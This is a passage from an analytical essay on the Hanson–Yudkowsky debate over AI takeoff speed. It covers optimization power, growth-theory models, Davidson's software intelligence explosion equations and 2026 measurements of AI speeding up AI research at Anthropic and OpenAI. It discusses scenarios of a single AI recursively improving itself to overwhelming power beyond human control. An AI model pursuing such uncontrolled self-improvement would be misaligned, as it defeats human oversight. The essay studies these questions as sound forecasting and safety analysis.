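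In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky also went through Hanson's list of events. He thought cells had mainly opened up new designs for evolution to find, and that whether they also counted as a change to the optimizer was "a matter of taste". DNA had opened up so many new designs that he thought perhaps any change that large should count as a change to the optimizer, and he cheerfully remarked that his abstractions were already breaking down. He considered many-celled animals a huge step that did not change how evolution worked. He denied that an innovation's impact is proportional to how much it changes the optimizer, and said that a big innovation with no such change is "allowed".

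That answers Hanson's charge of determinism, but it leaves very little that the historical record could contradict. A large jump may occur with or without a change to the optimizer, a change to the optimizer may produce no visible jump, and which events count as such changes is partly a matter of taste. The theory is testable in principle. Yudkowsky pointed out that a laboratory experiment could test whether evolution speeds up with the logarithm of population size. But he offered no such results, and Hanson's retort under *Observing Optimization* was fair: if the concepts had no useful link to history, Yudkowsky needed to link them to other data, or he had little reason to be confident in them.

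Yudkowsky replied that this depends on how much one demands of the concepts. Predicting the doubling time of the next stage of growth would require a close fit to data. He wanted to ask only easy questions, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils in Precambrian rock, or whether AI would fall into the narrow range that allows a gradual takeoff. The second question is harder than the first. Evolution rules out Precambrian rabbits at any plausible mutation rate, because rabbits descend from the first mammals, which appeared hundreds of millions of years later. Whether a takeoff is gradual depends on how strongly ability feeds back into improvement and how long each round takes, and Yudkowsky left both open.

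### What should a concept do before anyone relies on it?

Hanson's more general rule was that people should try new concepts "near", on things they know well, before applying them "far". He didn't accept that he was loosely comparing AI with past events while Yudkowsky was looking at underlying causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he pointed out that people describe a hammer differently for different purposes. They need its length, head mass and flexibility to work out how hard it hits, its volume and mass to work out how much effort it takes to carry, and its texture and colour to judge it as wall decoration. Each description is useful if it leaves out only what doesn't matter for its purpose, and none is deeper than the others.

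Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that volume and mass aren't quite enough, because a thin ten-foot pin has very little volume but is hard to fit in a toolbox. People notice this when they picture someone packing the box, so they choose their concepts by thinking about causes. The same kind of thinking can predict events that nobody has seen. A chemist who had never heard of anyone drinking hemlock could still predict, from how its poison acts on nerves and muscles, that it would kill Socrates. This is a good defence of causal reasoning about new things, but the chemist can rely on many earlier observations of how such molecules behave, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for the slope or efficiency of a mind's search.

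*Test Near, Apply Far* (2008) gives Hanson's reason for the rule. Concepts that seem to make sense of distant matters are very easy to invent, and very hard to prove wrong using distant evidence alone. If someone proposed a new kind of matter to explain the vast voids in the universe, we would want to find or make some nearby before putting much trust in the explanation. Companies sometimes asked Hanson whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on topics where many similar forecasts can be checked soon.

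Hanson also made a psychological argument in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008). He discussed a review in *Science* by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who reported that people think about distant things more abstractly. Students, for example, were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected it to take place further in the future. Hanson concluded that people are prone to see history as heading towards a grand conflict that some theory predicts, and to overlook a future full of varied creatures mostly getting along. Yudkowsky answered that a bias towards one picture of the future is no evidence for the opposite picture. He was right, and the research also casts doubt on Hanson's reasoning, because it found that distance makes people rely more on overall trends and less on local exceptions, and Hanson was extrapolating from a trend.

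### Growth theory as the alternative

Hanson preferred concepts from growth theory, the part of economics that models how labour, capital and new ideas increase an economy's output. Thousands of researchers had spent decades comparing these models with data and with each other. He thought the concepts suited the problem because, in a takeoff, a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge would suddenly grow faster.

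This approach led Hanson to guess that after the next jump the world economy might double in a week to a month, compared with roughly sixteen years in 2008. But he doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

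In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that a concept can fit past data without the data having tested it. His example was a growth model in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. With *N* ideas, the number of possible combinations is

$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

A hundred ideas can form 161,700 combinations of three, and two hundred can form about 1.3 million, so people soon have far more combinations than they can explore. After that, growth depends on how many people are exploring. But any other account in which ideas outnumber explorers would fit the same data, so a good fit doesn't support the claim that ideas combine in threes.

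Yudkowsky's example of Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, is more important for takeoff. One can attribute the doublings to the passage of time, rising investment, or the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. Human researchers' thinking speed hardly changes, so we can't learn from the records what would happen if they thought a hundred times faster. Growth theory's decades of success with human economies therefore don't settle which model to use when the researchers are AIs running on the chips. This is Yudkowsky's best reply, but it applies at least as strongly to his own theory. Hanson asked whether it made growth theory useless, or only as good as Yudkowsky's ideas, and Yudkowsky answered that no rule of futurism guarantees that your own concepts will win.

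Yudkowsky had also asked how Hanson would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson admitted that some imaginable observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. So someone following his rule could miss the most important event of an era. But an untested theory would not necessarily have done better, because the same observers could have invented any number of theories about what would come after apes, with no good way to tell which was right.

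Yudkowsky's last reply was that Hanson didn't follow the rule himself. Hanson had recommended his own 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, as an example of a promising approach. Yudkowsky objected that it modeled machine workers getting cheaper without considering minds that think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions an economist may add to a standard model before it no longer counts as tested. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, he compared the paper with his own model of researchers running on the chips they design, and thought his model was at least as well supported by experience.

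Hanson answered that his paper used "learning by doing", the standard idea that productivity rises with practice. He added that economists normally start with one total for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky thought this hid the main issue, since ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. If chips became a hundred times faster, a lab could run a hundred times as many researchers or the same number a hundred times as fast, and it would choose whichever worked better. The gain should therefore be at least as large as the gain from speeding up the researchers, if their work doesn't have to wait for factories or experiments.

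This exchange weakens Hanson's claim to be using tested concepts, because economists had tested learning by doing on human workers, not machine minds. He never stated how far a model may depart from tested ones, and appealed instead to the judgment of growth specialists. But the exchange leaves Yudkowsky's concepts untested. Economists can at least measure how quickly costs fall with practice in real industries and use that figure in a model, while Yudkowsky had no comparable figure for his.

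### Ngo asks for predictions

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar objection in written conversations with Yudkowsky. They discussed whether the early writing on recursive self-improvement had put too much faith in one powerful abstraction and too little thought into how such abstractions become messier in the real world. Yudkowsky didn't think messiness was the problem. He said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject, because AI had meanwhile become much more capable through large amounts of computing power, without redesigning itself. Ngo replied that the argument relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises. He still maintained that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself explosively,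 but said he had never claimed that AI would reach human level this way.

Ngo then asked what successful predictions the theory behind Yudkowsky's current worries had made. That theory was expected utility, in which an agent weighs each possible outcome by how much the agent wants it and how likely it is. Expected utility is a different concept from optimization power, but Yudkowsky relied on it in much the same way, as a simple pattern that should hold for any powerful mind. He said that its predictions are mostly too obvious to impress anyone, such as that people want some things more than others, or that they look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks the first. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Nobody counts that as a success because everyone already knew it, but the theory still explains it.

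Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts for something, but he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already have. He thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. He also thought a deep theory should turn out to be useful in unexpected places, as evolution and probability have. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, and that everyone has already seen what they did. He added that people who refuse to theorize about them will use some unstated theory instead. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out which way is probably north and sets off, though less confidently than if he had a map.

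It is reasonable to act on a best guess when no better evidence is available, but that doesn't answer Ngo's question about how confident to be. The theory's obvious successes also come from the part that nobody disputes. We can't infer how quickly an AI could improve itself from the fact that people have preferences and act on them. And Yudkowsky did give credit for advance predictions elsewhere. In a later conversation with Ngo, he counted GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had worked on the model, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it.

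### Hanson's later versions

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after their live debate that year, Hanson drew more specific conclusions from research on innovation. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that one team might get far ahead of everyone else by finding a few powerful insights into the architecture of minds. He replied that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that insights useful across a very wide range of tasks are rare. He expected future AI to owe its abilities mainly to knowledge and computing power. He also thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language and free hands let them accumulate culture, which required no great change in the brain's design. This is a better objection than a general complaint about untested concepts, because the progress of AI can count for or against it.

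Yudkowsky complained in 2012 that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past events it considers most similar and refuses to reconsider. Hanson replied in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He wrote that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had made a large and lasting jump only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor and could make a difference, but most new factors hadn't caused a jump, so he wanted a specific reason to think that this one would. Yudkowsky's reason was that it would change the basic structure of the optimizer. Hanson pointed out that nearly any process of economic or biological growth can be described as optimization, so the whole argument depends on Yudkowsky's judgment of which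 changes are basic.

By then Hanson had stated his rule more mildly. He wrote that a new problem may need some new concepts, and that a mature study of AI growth might eventually change how economists think about other kinds of growth. But until people saw AI substantially improving itself, he argued, economics should influence the study of AI more than the reverse. Yudkowsky moved partway towards Hanson's position in the same year by restating his own argument in terms of returns on investment.

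Hanson later restated the objection in terms of existing AI systems. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he wrote that the argument for a sudden takeoff assumes "much more of a lumpy conceptual essence to 'betterness'" than he found plausible. He observed that machine learning systems were similar in ability and were improving gradually. This is evidence against the idea that a few large insights separate good systems from bad ones. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden takeoff, because Yudkowsky expected the jump only once an AI could do AI research itself.

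## What later takeoff models measure, and how the 2008 expectations fared

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research that people tried to measure how much faster it had become. The models they use to interpret the results come partly from the 2008 debate, but measure quantities other than optimization power.

### Returns instead of bits

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the takeoff question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, and the question is how much more thinking it gets back each time. He kept his main arguments from 2008, including the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction and the claim that evolution hadn't needed exponentially more work for each gain in hominid brains. But he now wanted each side to write down its curve of returns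 and say which historical observations would count against it. The data he suggested included hominid evolution, Moore's Law and the improvement of chess programs.

He described three cases. In the "fizzle", *w* units of work return only log(*w*) units, so reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. Using base-two logarithms, a million units of work return about 19.9 units, and adding those to the original million raises the return by about 0.00003. In "combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, growth stays exponential and gradually speeds up as AIs do more of the economy's thinking. In the "explosion", one system improves itself far faster than humans could follow.

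The fizzle depends on what the returns are measured in. If each of those 19.9 units were a doubling of the AI's working speed, the AI would become a million times as fast. So we can't tell whether to expect a fizzle or an explosion just from knowing that returns are logarithmic.

The 2013 paper also distinguishes fast feedback from slow feedback. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, took two minutes to double its output instead of a tenth of a second, because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. An AI gets fast feedback if it can improve itself without waiting for a new chip factory.

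The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase "optimization power" back in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a simple formula:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, and "recalcitrance" to mean how hard the system is to improve. His optimization power has little in common with Yudkowsky's beyond the name, and it needs no preference ranking or baseline. Doubling a research team with equally good people doubles Bostrom's quantity, whereas doubling the number of blind guesses adds only about one bit to Yudkowsky's score.

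If an AI does its own design work, the numerator of Bostrom's fraction grows with the AI's intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls. This is a clear way to state the disagreement, but it doesn't predict how recalcitrance will change.

### How many doublings does a doubling buy?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, put the question in a form that people can try to answer with data. They consider what happens if AI fully automates AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. Software efficiency, *S*, is how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. The key number, *r*, is how many times *S* doubles each time cumulative research effort, *E*, doubles, so in suitable units *S* = *E*^*r*.

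When AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of research done each month. So *dE/dt* = *S*, and

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=rE^{\,r-1}\frac{dE}{dt}=rS^{\,1-1/r}\cdot S=rS^{\,2-1/r}$$

This is the earlier equation *dy/dt* = *y*^*a* with *a* = 2 − 1/*r*, apart from a constant. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls as the software improves.

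*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. The table shows how much difference the value of *r* makes if the first doubling takes six months and nothing else slows progress.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 9,000 years |
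| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | about 15 months |

Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. These estimates compare the growth of research effort in a field, such as image recognition, with the fall in the computing power needed for a given result. Research effort is hard to count, and all the data come from human researchers. The range also includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. Still, Yudkowsky had no estimate for this number in 2008.

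Even a high *r* doesn't mean that growth continues indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much research speeds up when AI takes over, how quickly extra researchers working in parallel stop helping, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace from software and computing power combined, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. That would be extremely fast, though much slower than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind.

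The main objection is that research needs computing power as well as thought. Eth and Davidson discuss two versions of it, that training a new system from scratch takes months and that testing an idea often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They argue that there may be ways around both, partly because better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for training and experiments.

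If labour and experiments instead matter equally in the model, four times the labour with the same experiments only doubles the effective research effort. *dE/dt* is then the square root of *S*, and growth accelerates only if *r* is above 2, so the middle estimate of 1.2 would no longer be enough. If better software also lets researchers run proportionally more experiments on the same chips, the threshold goes back to 1.

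### What people measured in 2026

The most detailed measurement comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

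They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

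METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points a year. Multiplying the whole scale by ten wouldn't change that comparison, but stretching one end more than the other would. The phrase also describes a speed, whereas *r* determines whether the speed will keep rising. A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace for years.

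Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. If total progress doubles while computing power grows as before, progress in algorithms must speed up more, perhaps two or three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, this requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out faster when people find them faster, so Cotra guessed the current labour multiple was about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

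The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculated range depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research. If that contribution were a third instead of half, the range of four to nine would become eight to 27. Self-reports are also weak evidence. But the calculation shows why a doubling of overall progress could involve a much larger change in how researchers work.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the findings to reassess each step of the feedback loop. More capable AI had increased research labour much more than he expected. The extra labour had led to faster progress even though computing power wasn't growing any faster, and he took this to rule out the strongest bottleneck theories. But he thought experiments could still become a bottleneck later, and that an explosion "still could go either way".

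In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist explained much of the speed-up more simply, by the introduction of "reasoning" models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's showed a similar change a year later. If AI-assisted research were an additional cause, one might expect the leading models to have sped up a second time, and they hadn't. This explanation fits the timing well, and METR also thought that other factors had mattered in late 2025. But it can't rule out METR's view, based on the redacted evidence, that AI has become the main reason the faster pace has continued.

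OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

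Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that lines of code per person at OpenAI had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against METR's conclusion. We would expect this pattern if computing power limits the number of experiments, but researchers could still make faster progress by choosing better ones.

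Benchmarks may also greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success on benchmarks and in real work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, OpenAI's internal figures also show substantial improvement.

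None of these measurements uses optimization power in bits. They count index points, completed tasks, lines of code and experiments per researcher.

### The 2008 expectations

*Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, which Yudkowsky wrote the day after *Hard Takeoff*, describes what his analysis allowed and what it ruled out. In one permitted scenario, programmers who only partly understand intelligence push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. The AI can't do AI theory or improve itself much, and it already uses so much hardware that adding more doesn't make it take off. Yudkowsky thought this scenario unlikely and wrote that it would count as "a hit against me to some degree".

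This is a good description of how AI developed up to the early 2020s and for some time after. Companies trained ever larger models on huge amounts of hardware without understanding in detail how they worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people writing the code for the first Claude, then using chatbots for short snippets, and then handing whole files to coding agents. AI took over the work in stages, with no sudden jump when it began to help. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this history counts against his view.

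Yudkowsky also ruled out programmers pushing an AI past the level of a very smart human and it then improving smoothly, without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an explosion. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It is not yet clear whether he was right. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks without human help, and progress has been slow enough for people to study it with interviews and surveys. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

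That makes it possible to say indefinitely that the decisive ability hasn't arrived. A fairer test could use Davidson's figures. He expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast once AI automates all of AI research, even if no explosion follows. If AI took over all the research and progress stayed at about that pace for years, Yudkowsky's prediction would have failed. If each further doubling of ability came sooner than the last, until humans could no longer keep up, he would have been right about the main point.

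Yudkowsky also ruled out the scenario he thought Hanson considered most likely, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. In that scenario, many specialized AIs each match humans in one field, trade knowledge and skills, and collectively speed up the whole economy. Yudkowsky argued that human-level work in a field such as biology research requires a mind that could also learn many other jobs. He was largely right. The leading systems are general models, and the same models both write code and monitor training runs.

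He was less successful in predicting that improvements would stay inside one system. He reasoned that AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that they could share little of what they learned. He allowed that this could change, and it has. The leading companies now build broadly similar models, and a method that works at one soon appears at others. Reasoning models gave OpenAI a lead for a while, and then Anthropic caught up. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the information could speed up other developers, which would make little sense if useful discoveries couldn't spread. Secrecy could still keep future improvements local, especially if AI produces them faster than rivals can copy them.

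These mistakes came from assumptions about how people would build AI and how easily projects could share ideas. Optimization power doesn't imply either assumption, so the mistakes aren't evidence against the measure. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's success in predicting general systems isn't evidence for it.

By 2021, Yudkowsky had conceded that AI had reached its abilities at that point without the self-redesign he had emphasized. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, describes modern AIs as grown rather than crafted. It warns of machines that outthink humanity and that nobody knows how to control, and such machines would be dangerous even if they took years to arrive.

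Hanson's record is also mixed. In 2011 he expected AI to owe its abilities mainly to knowledge and computing power, which fits the way companies have built it. He also thought that insights useful across a very wide range of tasks were rare. Reasoning models are at least a partial exception. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year after those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The gain may be narrower than it looks, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

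Hanson argued in 2013 that economics should guide the study of AI growth until people saw AI substantially improving itself. METR's findings suggest that AI has begun to do this, but forecasters still use economics. Davidson and Houlden derive their equations from a standard growth model, in which new ideas become harder to find as research proceeds. They apply it to the loop that Yudkowsky considered decisive, in which the research produces the researchers.
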